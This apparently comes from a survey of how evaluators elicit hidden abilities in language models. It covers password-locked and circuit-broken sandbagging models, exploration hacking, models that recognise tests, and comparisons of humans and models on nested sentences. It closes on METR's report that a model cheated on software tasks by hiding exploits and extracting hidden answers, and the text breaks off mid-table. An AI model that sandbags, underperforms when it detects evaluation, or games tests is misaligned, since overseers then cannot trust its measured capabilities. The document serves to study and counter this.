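Grafting also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third. For writing code, it recovered 92% to 105% on three models specialised in programming and 39% on a general one. The techniques called "activation steering" can therefore recover anything from almost nothing to everything on the same model, so a classification that gives them all a single rating is too coarse.

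However, grafting took v and t* from honest runs that used the password, which an evaluator would normally lack. Two to five pairs of honest and locked runs were enough, and they could come from a harmless subject. Grafting recovered about 90% of a hidden ability to answer questions about hazardous subjects when the pairs came from school science, but only about 28% without any use of the password. Fine-tuning instead needs correct answers, which are often easier to get than a password.

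The choice of layer also matters. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) proposes that early layers produce a signal to underperform, which a later layer uses to determine the answer. An edit made too early gets overwritten, and one made too late leaves the wrong answer in place. Grafting at the best single layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models.

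Measured recovery in circuit-broken models also depends heavily on the scoring rule. On a released model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when Le and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. In a circuit-broken model they built themselves, grafting recovered nothing and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the ability was still there and the password restored it. So while fine-tuning is the best-supported of the three classes, a failed attempt doesn't show that an ability is absent.

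### Counting the parameters it takes

Recovery measures how much of an ability comes back, but not how much the evaluator had to change the model to get it back. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) studies the size of that change by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. In models with billions of parameters, training between 10 and 100 recovered up to half of the difference between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

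At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is far too little to contain a complex new ability, so most of what the fine-tuned model does must have been available already.

The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the recovery fits a logistic curve. If k is the number of parameters, one such curve is:

recovery(k) = 1 / (1 + (k₅₀ / k)^s)

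Here k₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the difference, and s sets how steep the curve is. With made-up values of k₅₀ = 100 and s = 0.64, ten parameters recover 19%, a thousand recover 81% and ten thousand recover 95%. An evaluator could use k₅₀ to measure how deeply an ability is hidden. An ability with a k₅₀ of 100 would be lightly hidden, while one with a k₅₀ of a million would be deeply hidden or might be missing. Compute-equivalent gain, by contrast, does not distinguish an ability that the model already had from a new one.

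The count is an upper bound on the smallest number needed, because better-chosen parameters or better training might lower it. It also depends on the training data. Part of the early gain may come from learning the answer format.

A related measure counts information instead of parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how badly the model predicts each correct answer just before it trains on it, and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the final model:

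EDL = Σ loss(answer i, before training on it) − n × loss(final model on new questions)

Suppose two models guess blindly among four options, so their loss is 2 bits per question. One has a hidden ability, and after a single example its loss falls to 0.1 bits per question. Over 100 questions, its EDL is (2 + 99 × 0.1) − 100 × 0.1, or 1.9 bits. The other has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 over the 100 questions, so its EDL is about 95 bits. The two models had identical scores before training and nearly identical scores afterwards, but the second absorbed about fifty times as much information.

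*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. This result held in several model families, on tasks that include arithmetic and reading comprehension.

However, a low count does not prove that the model already had the ability. A model with no knowledge of the subject could learn "always answer B" from very few bits. Both measures are most convincing for abilities too complex to encode in the information that training supplied.

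### When fine-tuning puts a limit on an ability

Safety evaluators want to conclude that a model can't do something dangerous if it still fails after fine-tuning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out three conditions that this conclusion depends on. A model that underperforms on the test must also underperform during training, or there is nothing to correct. The training signal must penalise the underperformance, and the training must succeed in removing it.

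The condition about training can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If a model sandbags only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training never covers the task it sandbags on. Oak's behaviour on the hacking test was a small example of this. Demonstrations can also differ from what the model would write. If the model can detect that someone else wrote them, it might imitate them well during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

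The quality of the training signal is limited by the people or programs that supply it. Human demonstrations may fall short of what the model could do, and human judges may not recognise its best work. Redwood Research points out that models can also do better with strategies unlike those of humans. On one benchmark for AI research, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to imitate the experts might make it perform worse.

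Training can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few demonstrations. Training penalizes rare underperformance only slightly, so it may persist. In reinforcement learning, a model might avoid good strategies so consistently that training never finds one to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes it, is a more speculative worry and would require very advanced abilities.

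Redwood Research is still fairly optimistic about fine-tuning. It argues that getting a model to stop sandbagging is a simple change, so a few examples should often be enough, just as a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests. In the same post, Redwood also doubted that models of the time could sandbag selectively. That is less reassuring now, because Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models already had many of the prerequisites by the end of 2025, including behaving differently under evaluation and imitating weaker systems.

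### Do built-in locks resemble natural ones?

Researchers created all the locks described so far. Greenblatt and colleagues list reasons why abilities might be harder to elicit in natural cases. A lock can be a simple rule about a password, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their training also made the hidden ability unusually prominent, because the model used it whenever the password was present.

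One experiment tested whether it matters that the lock was added by fine-tuning at the end of training. In a toy task, small models had to apply a series of functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and received the lock later, while others had the lock from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but they did unlock. This suggests that results from fine-tuned locks are somewhat too optimistic about how easily models can be unlocked.

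Models that learn to sandbag through reinforcement learning are arguably closer to a natural case, because nobody shows them which wrong answers to give. Le and colleagues rewarded a model for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested, in varied ways, that it was being evaluated. Grafting recovered 99% of the difference. But when they trained models to underperform in longer written answers, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs.

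Le and colleagues also compared the directions that separate honest from locked signals. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced nearly unrelated directions, and a direction from prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% when applied to a fine-tuned lock. They did not test natural sandbagging, and since the artificial cases differ so much from each other, there is little reason to expect a natural case to match any of them.

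*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking how natural a model organism is, as well as whether it shows the trait. This involves comparing the organism with the original model and checking whether it has kept its general abilities. The paper's review of earlier work finds that researchers routinely reported whether the trait appeared, but seldom whether the model's written reasoning and internal signals still looked natural.

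Some evidence comes from ordinary models that were never locked. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on just 29 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially at reasoning, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse. The large model's reasoning ability was probably latent, and it was about as easy to elicit as deliberately hidden capabilities are. The small models' failure is harder to interpret, since they may have lacked the ability or needed a different method.

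In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the parameter count to behaviours rather than abilities, in both built and natural cases. A large automated search had already found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

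Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each of three behaviours while updating 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. The model reached 64% of the fully trained level for false claims about running code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. When they updated all of the adapter's parameters, the model learned all three. The method also distinguished models with artificial hidden behaviours from matching models without them, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do.

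These results make it more plausible that "needs little training to appear" means the same thing in built and natural models. They don't show whether this holds for abilities, because any capable model can already write an angry message, and the training only changes how readily it does so. Old open models might offer a better test. Later prompting work has shown that early evaluations of some of them missed a good deal of what the models could do, so researchers could check whether today's methods would have found those abilities without hints about which prompts worked.

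## Prompting a model and testing a person: the case of nested sentences

When researchers don't know the best score an ordinary model can reach, they often compare the model with people. If people pass a test that the model fails, the model seems to lack something that people have. That conclusion assumes both took the same test, and a dispute about grammar shows how easily the tests can differ.

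### Nested sentences in Italian and English

The dispute is about sentences like this one:

*The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red.*

A statement about the man sits inside a statement about the keys. "Keys" is plural and takes "are", while "man" is singular and takes "holds". A reader who loses track of the man may expect "hold", because the nouns on both sides of "man" are plural. In principle, a speaker could nest clauses like this indefinitely. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting, which they call recursion, as a hallmark of human language.

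*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared Italian speakers with an Italian LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Earlier work had found that an English LSTM relied on just two of its 1,300 units to carry a subject's number (singular or plural) to a distant verb. The researchers therefore predicted that the outer subject would occupy these units and the network would fail to carry the inner subject's number to its verb. The Italian network did fail in this way, doing worse than guessing when the two subjects differed in number and a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb.

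Sixty-one psychology students each read 540 sentences and judged whether they were correct. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb of the wrong number, and the rest were fillers with other kinds of error. Although the outer verb is further from its subject, the students made more mistakes on the inner one, as the network did, but they stayed above chance.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in English on four sizes of GPT-2, which is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and nothing else, then compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms.

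| Inner verb | Italian LSTM | GPT-2 models | Italian students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | Above chance, with many errors | Almost no errors | Above chance |
| Three words away, with nouns that differ in number | Below chance | Below chance in one arrangement | Above chance |

GPT-2 failed on the arrangement in the sample sentence, where a singular subject stands between two plural nouns. The failure is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because all four models stayed above chance on the outer verb. But within that arrangement it was systematic. GPT-2 tended to choose the wrong verb, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

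### Lampinen's retest

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the people had received help that the models had not. The two experiments differed in several other ways too:

| | Italian students | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Instructions, and 40 practice sentences in each of two sessions | None |
| Feedback | After every answer | None |
| Earlier words | Each word stays on screen for a quarter of a second | All earlier words remain available |
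| Response | "Correct" or "incorrect", after the whole sentence | Probabilities of two verb forms |
| What counts as an error | Missing a wrong verb | Giving the wrong verb a higher probability |

By the last sentence, a student had received feedback on more than 500 earlier ones. Nothing in GPT-2's prompt indicated that the fragment came from a grammar test. It could equally have come from a carelessly written web page, where the wrong verb is a fairly likely continuation.

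Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind transformer, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. He put either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost every structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

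Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), the students seemed to be near chance the first few times they saw the hardest structures, even after training. Their overall score therefore reflects what they learned during the experiment as well as what they could do beforehand.

The retest changed the model as well as the prompt, and Chinchilla is larger than any version of GPT-2. But size alone is unlikely to explain the better results. Millière notes that GPT-3, which is larger than either Chinchilla model tested, also failed to beat chance on these sentences without examples. The prompt clearly mattered, since each Chinchilla model did better with eight examples than with two.

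Adding examples did not remove the other differences. The students could not look back at earlier words, while a transformer can. "Above chance" is also a less definite result for the students than for a model choosing between two verbs. Up to two-thirds of the students' sentences contained a fault, so a student who pressed "incorrect" at random two-thirds of the time would catch two-thirds of the wrong verbs without reading them. The researchers reported false alarms separately, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

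### Did the examples teach the task?

A critic could object that the examples taught Chinchilla what the test was meant to measure. Lappin reports Lampinen's reply that the two-example prompt contains fewer examples and less information than the human participants received. The same objection should also apply to the students' score, since they were given 80 practice sentences.

That deals with fairness, but the critic may care more about what the model could do before it saw any examples. A system that knows nothing about English agreement can't learn it from two short sentences. The examples can show that the text is a list of carefully written sentences, and they might also provide a shortcut. If both examples had a plural first noun and a singular inner verb, a model could copy that pattern and get the sample sentence right. An evaluator can vary the examples so that no such pattern works,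 or leave the tested structure out of them.

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models comprehension questions about seven difficult structures. None of these structures appeared in the examples given to the models. One was double nesting, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by "Who did the student like?" Four others were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. One example was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The question was whether the man hunted the deer, and the expected answer was no.

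| | Double nesting | Garden-path sentences (average) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 98.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 25.0% | 42.5% |

Strong models from 2025 evidently did not need examples of double nesting to understand it. This doesn't prove that Chinchilla didn't need them either, but it makes the critic's explanation less necessary. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences strain working memory, which models have more of than people, while garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

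The human scores in this study are low partly because of the test conditions. Each person saw two practice items and then a single test sentence, shown one word at a time, and had five seconds to answer. A missing answer counted as wrong. The design prevents fatigue and learning, but it means people did not get the experience that seems to have helped the Italian students.

Comparing each group with itself avoids some of these problems. Amouyal and colleagues paired every difficult sentence with an easier one, such as "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". Time pressure affects both versions, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of sentence structure better than either score alone. People did worse on the difficult versions, and so did models, except those weak enough to fail both versions or strong enough to pass both.

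### Would more time help a model?

People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than ignorance of the grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that no comparable distinction applies to current models. It finds no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how they handle such sentences.

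The results for models with written reasoning count against this. On double nesting, reasoning raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 61 points and that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 33. It lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 27 points, so extra processing helps only a model that can use it. Millière and Rathkopf give another example, an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few rounds it ranked "jars" higher, but after more rounds it ranked "glow sticks", the correct answer, higher.

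The same paper's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a language model's probabilities combine correctness with likelihood. People, however, can recognise a sentence as correct but unlikely, as with heavy nesting, or as likely but incorrect, as with "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Testing a model on minimal pairs reduces the problem, because both versions of a heavily nested sentence are about equally strange, but it doesn't produce a separate judgment of correctness.

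A model that handles two levels of nesting may still fail at six. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on 360 sentences with one to six levels. As the nesting deepened, accuracy fell and the models' advantage on plausible sentences over implausible ones grew. The median gap exceeded 25 points. A model can guess that a dog chased a cat without working out the grammar, so its accuracy on plausible sentences overstates how well it follows the structure.

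A model might also handle nesting in a way that people do not. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this would not make its ability less genuine, as long as its method is general. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that only a human strategy counts. On their view, the fall in accuracy as nesting deepens is relevant evidence about a model's competence, but its ability to consult every earlier word at once is not an objection.

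### What an evaluator can do with a model but not with a person

The Italian students and GPT-2 received different treatment partly because researchers can do different things with each.

| | With a model | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | The evaluator can reset it and repeat the question | The person remembers the question |
| Number of answers | Thousands, at little cost | Limited by time, money and fatigue |
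| Earlier conversation | The evaluator can rewrite it, or start the answer | The person knows what was said |
| Measurements | Answers, and often probabilities and internal states | Answers, reaction times, eye movements and brain activity |
| Changes | The evaluator can retrain a copy or switch off parts | Teaching is possible, but nobody can undo it |
| Background | The prompt has to supply much of the context | The person brings assumptions about what tests are like |
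| Body | Usually none | Tiredness, attention, sight and movement affect the result |

Amouyal and colleagues collected 5,380 human answers and used only one from each participant, to prevent learning and fatigue. The Italian students completed two 45-minute sessions, and Lakretz and colleagues attribute some of their mistakes on easy sentences to lapses of attention. An evaluator can reset a model and ask it the same question with one word changed. They can also return to the point where a conversation took a surprising turn and try a different reply.

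An evaluator can edit a model's transcript by inserting an answer the model never gave, or by writing the first words of its answer, and see how the model continues. This has no good equivalent with people. Testing GPT-2 on "The keys that the man near the cabinets" is a simple version, because the model has to continue a sentence it did not begin. Some commercial interfaces don't let evaluators start the model's answer, and some don't return probabilities.

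Examining a model's internals can show why it fails. Lakretz and colleagues switched off the most important units in 20 Italian-language networks. Removing two units took average performance below chance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb. This makes their explanation of the LSTM's failure more convincing than the failure alone would. They had no comparable explanation for GPT-2, so its failure could still have come from a missing ability or an unhelpful prompt.

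Experimenters can easily overlook people's background assumptions because they share them. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave people the kind of misleading and irrelevant instructions that earlier work had given models, and concluded that the earlier work had relied on oversimplified assumptions about what people would do. A claim that models follow instructions worse than people needs data from people who received the same instructions.

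The same material can affect people and models differently. Lappin describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, in which people and models rated how natural a sentence was after seeing a picture. The picture had little effect on people's ratings, but it moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale, lowering them for good sentences and raising them for bad ones. Unrelated text before a sentence has this effect on people too. The suggested explanation is that people can ignore a picture while they read, whereas a model has learned to use everything in its context. An evaluator who leaves irrelevant material in a prompt because people would ignore it may make the task harder for the model.

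### Tests the model has already seen

Psychologists publish their experiments, often with the questions, the expected answers and a discussion of common mistakes. All of this may end up in a model's training data. In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues criticise many studies for copying published tests without changing the wording or the order of the tasks.

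A model's result can be impossible to interpret when the model may have seen the test in training. GPT-3 showed some of the biases that people show in well-known decision problems, while later models mostly did not. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the later models may have become better at reasoning, may have seen the problems before, or both. The same uncertainty now applies to the nested sentences, because Lakretz and colleagues released their English test set in 2021 as part of a public benchmark. A good score from a model trained since then could partly reflect exposure to it.

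These sentences are easy to replace. The researchers generated the Italian ones from templates and a vocabulary of 10 nouns, 19 verbs and 4 prepositions. A program could make thousands more from different words. For material that templates can't produce, an evaluator can use text published after the model's training ended, as Jang and colleagues did, though using such text is harder when the model can search the web.

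Changing a test can also change what it measures. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model sees ABC become ABE and must change MNO in the same way. Models did as well as people or better. Other researchers then used a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse. The researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which models did badly without a tool. People also had to keep track of positions, but they could look back at the printed alphabet. Evaluations of AI agents have a similar problem when tasks are accidentally harder for agents than for people.

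### Wording

People also respond to wording, but experimenters can usually rely on them to understand two reasonable versions of an instruction in the same way. Lappin reports a 2026 study by Ilinykh and colleagues that gave people and five models a short or a long prompt for writing a story about a series of film images. The long prompt asked for more attention to each image. These are the average coherence scores, where higher is better:

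| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.38 |

People came first with both prompts, but the order of the models changed with the wording. Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-4o on the short prompt and fell 0.05 behind on the long one, while Llama 4 Scout nearly caught up with the others. Some of these changes may be noise.

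In the Wharton experiments of 2025, large effects on single questions mostly cancelled out over the whole test. Less will cancel out in an evaluation with only a few dozen questions, so Amouyal and colleagues combined two system prompts with four orderings of the examples and averaged over all eight combinations.

### What counts as one participant

A study that tests 61 students has 61 participants, but it is less clear how many participants there are when one model answers 61 times. An evaluator could count the model as one participant, because every answer comes from the same weights, or count each combination of weights and instructions as a separate participant, because different instructions can produce very different behaviour.

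The choice affects the statistics. Suppose a test has n questions and a model answers each of them k times. Let b be the standard deviation, across questions, of the model's chance of success, and w the typical standard deviation of repeated answers to one question. The standard error of the average score is:

√(b² / n + w² / (n × k))

With 100 questions, b = 0.4 and w = 0.3, one answer per question gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. A thousand answers per question lower it only to 4 points, because repetition removes only the randomness within each question. Writing more questions would reduce the error far more. Neither step would show how a different model would do, just as testing one student a thousand times would reveal little about students in general. The 20 Italian networks are a better counterpart to a sample of people, though they varied much less than models from different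 companies do.

Developers train chat models to play a particular character, the assistant. In 2026, Anthropic surveyed evidence for the view that this persona accounts for much of an AI assistant's behaviour. Anthropic recommends reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms, but leaves open whether something outside the persona also influences what the system does. If the persona is the participant, a prompt that assigns a different role may bring in a different participant with the same weights. Evaluators should then try several roles to find out what the weights can do, but keep the role fixed when studying the assistant.

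### When a model recognises a test

The Italian students had signed a consent form, so they knew they were in an experiment, but they did not know what the researchers hoped to find. Psychologists have long worried that participants guess the purpose of a study and act accordingly. A model receives no consent form, but a prompt can reveal a test in other ways, such as lettered options, an unusually tidy problem, or a sentence about men near cabinets holding keys, which few people write except to test grammar.

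Recognition is different from contamination. A model that was never trained on a particular sentence may still detect that the sentence comes from a grammar test. This could raise its score if the model then attends to the grammar, or lower it if the model has some reason to underperform.

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that leading models already reacted to signs of a test in 2025. In 2026, Le and colleagues trained a model to fail under evaluation, which shows that a model can learn such a reaction, but not how often ordinary models learn it. An evaluator can look for the effect by putting the same problem in two prompts, one resembling an exam and the other a real request. A difference in scores would be a warning sign, but it could also come from the wording, so the comparison needs several versions of each prompt.

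### What to keep from experimental psychology

Hagendorff and colleagues want researchers to keep the logic of psychological experiments. An experimenter starts with a hypothesis about how the model does a task, and designs the questions so that different hypotheses predict different answers. The nested sentences illustrate this well. A model might track the inner subject, copy the number of the nearest noun, or copy the number of the first noun:

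| Beginning of the sentence | Tracks the inner subject | Copies the nearest noun | Copies the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man near the cabinets … | holds | hold | hold |
| The keys that the man near the cabinet … | holds | holds | hold |
| The key that the man near the cabinets … | holds | hold | holds |

One of the shortcuts would get every answer right on a test with only the second or third kind of sentence. GPT-2 scored below chance on the first kind, where both shortcuts lead to the wrong verb.

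Hagendorff and colleagues also recommend large sets of varied prompts, since a few convenient questions may not be representative. Examples in a prompt need care because models can favour an answer that appears often among them or near the end. The researchers are also wary of personality questionnaires and other tests that ask a model to describe itself, because the answers depend so much on the prompt. They treat these answers as facts about a model with a particular prompt, rather than about the model in general.

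### What has to change

Other habits from human research also transfer poorly. Psychologists once tested other primates' memory for faces mostly with human faces, and concluded that people were uniquely good at recognising faces. The animals did much better with faces of their own species. Millière and Rathkopf borrow the term "species-fair" from comparative psychology for tests that place similar extra demands on both groups. Giving both groups identical materials doesn't always achieve this, since some pictures distracted only the models.

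A fair test of a language model has to start from what the model was trained to do, which for a base model is to predict text. If a prompt reads like a struggling pupil's homework, a wrong answer may be an excellent prediction, and the evaluator then learns about the implied pupil but very little about the limits of the model's ability. Chat models have had further training, but they still adapt to the kind of text they are given. An evaluator therefore has to distinguish what a model can predict from the kind of writer a particular prompt leads it to imitate.

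Exploration can also play a larger part than it does with people. Biologists often watch animals for years before they design an experiment, because an experiment tests only what somebody has thought of. With a model, a researcher can move from observation to experiment within minutes. After an unexpected answer, the researcher can restore the exact conversation and remove one phrase at a time until the answer changes. But someone who tries hundreds of prompts will find a few striking results by luck, so a pattern found this way needs confirmation on new questions. Reproducing the pattern also requires the same model, and companies sometimes change the model behind an interface without notice.

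### Methods for drawing out what experts know

Researchers who build expert systems or training courses have a different tradition of elicitation. They try to draw out what a specialist knows, such as how an experienced nurse notices that a patient is getting worse. Their methods fall roughly into three families.

Interviews range from open conversation to fixed questions, and the interviewer often asks the expert to work through a difficult case in detail. An expert can tell the interviewer that a question misses the point. A model can too, but it often accepts the terms of a question, so a long interview may reflect the interviewer's ideas more than the model's knowledge. To check how much earlier questions influenced an answer, the interviewer can reset the model and ask again without them.

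Process tracing studies experts as they work, for instance by having a doctor think aloud during a diagnosis. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a chain of thought. Researchers using think-aloud methods try to disturb the expert's normal thinking as little as possible. But asking a model to write out its steps is an elicitation method as well as a way of recording the process. The written steps may also leave out whatever determined the answer.

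Conceptual techniques map how an expert organises a subject, for example by having the expert sort cards into groups or rate how similar pairs of concepts are. Thirty concepts make 435 pairs, which would take a doctor a tedious afternoon to rate but are easy for a model. An evaluator can have a model rate every pair in both orders, with several wordings of the question, and compare the ratings with the distances between the concepts' embeddings.

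All three families are meant to elicit what someone knows, whereas most capability tests measure performance. Both people and models can do well on one and badly on the other. A native speaker may choose "holds" without being able to state the rule, and a model may state the rule perfectly and still give "hold" the higher probability.

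## Evaluators' checklists for elicitation, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that classify model failures rather than elicitation methods. A list of methods gives an evaluator little help in deciding what to try after a failure, but the way a run went wrong often indicates what would fix it and whether the fix is likely to take little work.

Other groups that have since written checklists for language model evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute, an international network of similar bodies, the US standards agency NIST, the drafters of an EU code of practice and a large group of behavioural scientists. Some items concern the conduct of the experiment, such as whether the evaluator kept the final test questions separate. Others concern the range of methods the evaluator tried. An evaluator who followed every rule of good conduct but tried only a single poor prompt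 could still underestimate the model's capabilities, even if the result was precise and reproducible.

### Sorting failures by what would fix them

METR wanted a score that represents what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. It also wanted to make cheating by developers harder. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying abilities, and an evaluator who actively tries to raise the score is more likely to undo such an adjustment. The guidelines sort failures into three kinds:

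| Kind | Definition | Examples | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | Software cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fixes it, even during the final test |
| Real failure | There is no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept; it struggles to use something it read earlier | Tries to fix it on development tasks, then counts whatever remains |
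| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on development tasks and counts whatever remains |

Failures caused by bugs in the agent, the task or the testing infrastructure are always spurious. Other spurious failures come from the model's habits, such as waiting for approval from a person who isn't there. GPT-5 had a similar habit of offering more help in Codex. A model may also fail because it lacks a basic fact that one line in the prompt could supply, such as the current date or how its tools work.

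METR gives three signs that a model's bad habit is spurious: an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, an evaluator can correct a model's habit of always underestimating how many tokens a plan will use. If the model underestimates and overestimates about equally often, METR counts the failure as real.

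The procedure needs one set of tasks for development and another for the final test:

1. Give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. Give it a scaffold with chain of thought, a command line and some way to manage long tasks.
2. Run the development tasks, find the most important causes of failure and fix them. Stop once every spurious failure has a fix and no major type of failure is left. It is also acceptable to stop after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.
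3. Run the test tasks. For each spurious failure, fix the problem and repeat the run, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
4. Leave the other failures as they are, and describe why each run fell short.

Another organisation can then read the transcripts and check whether the evaluator classified the failures correctly. METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluator fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task, the task may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. If the total falls after the evaluator removes or repeats runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, because fixing spurious failures should only raise the total.

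At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team might find a strategy that works by trying a hundred of them. A companion protocol from METR (2024) places this elicitation work before the final test and adds guidance on allowing for any elicitation gap that may remain. It recommends protective measures based on the resulting score.

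METR based the three kinds on its experience with agents. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the kinds form natural clusters and respond to elicitation as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Which failures count as real also changes as tools improve. METR's examples of real failures include an agent that can't compress what it needs from a long task into its context. By 2026, a scaffold could often handle this with compaction. An evaluator in 2024 could have followed the guidelines correctly and counted such failures against the model.

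### Three failed runs

Suppose an agent has to add up 60 invoices in several currencies, converting each at the exchange rate for its date, and save the total in a file. It fails three times:

| Run | What happened | Kind of failure | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | After 12 invoices, the agent writes instructions for a person to finish the job | Spurious | State in the prompt that nobody else will do the work, and repeat the run |
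| B | The agent checks each invoice three times and runs out of tokens at number 41 | Tradeoff | Show the remaining budget, then see whether other development tasks suffer from less checking |
| C | The agent finishes, but converts the last 20 invoices at today's rate | Probably real | Have the agent keep the conversion rule in a notes file, or train it on similar long tasks |

The guidelines would let the evaluator count Run A as a success. Repeating the run is safer, because the agent never produced a total and might have failed on the later invoices for some other reason.

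Run C is the hardest to classify. If the scaffold deleted the instruction about exchange rates before the agent reached invoice 41, the failure is spurious because the software caused it. If the instruction was still in the context, the model probably has trouble using earlier information. The answer looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to check what the model received at each step.

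Classifying the failures narrows the search for a remedy to the prompt, the budget or the agent's memory, which is much more efficient than working through dozens of prompting techniques. But the scheme only leads evaluators to remedies they already know about.

### Successes that may not count

METR's guidelines contain much less about undeserved successes. Evaluators should exclude a task if they have specific evidence that the model memorised the solution, such as long verbatim quotations, but a surprisingly high score is not enough. METR was concerned that developers might dismiss genuine successes as flukes to make a model look less dangerous. It therefore recommended changing and rerunning a task only if it had a clear bug or if people now found it significantly easier.

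METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks in June of that year. Using its ReAct scaffold, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

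The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
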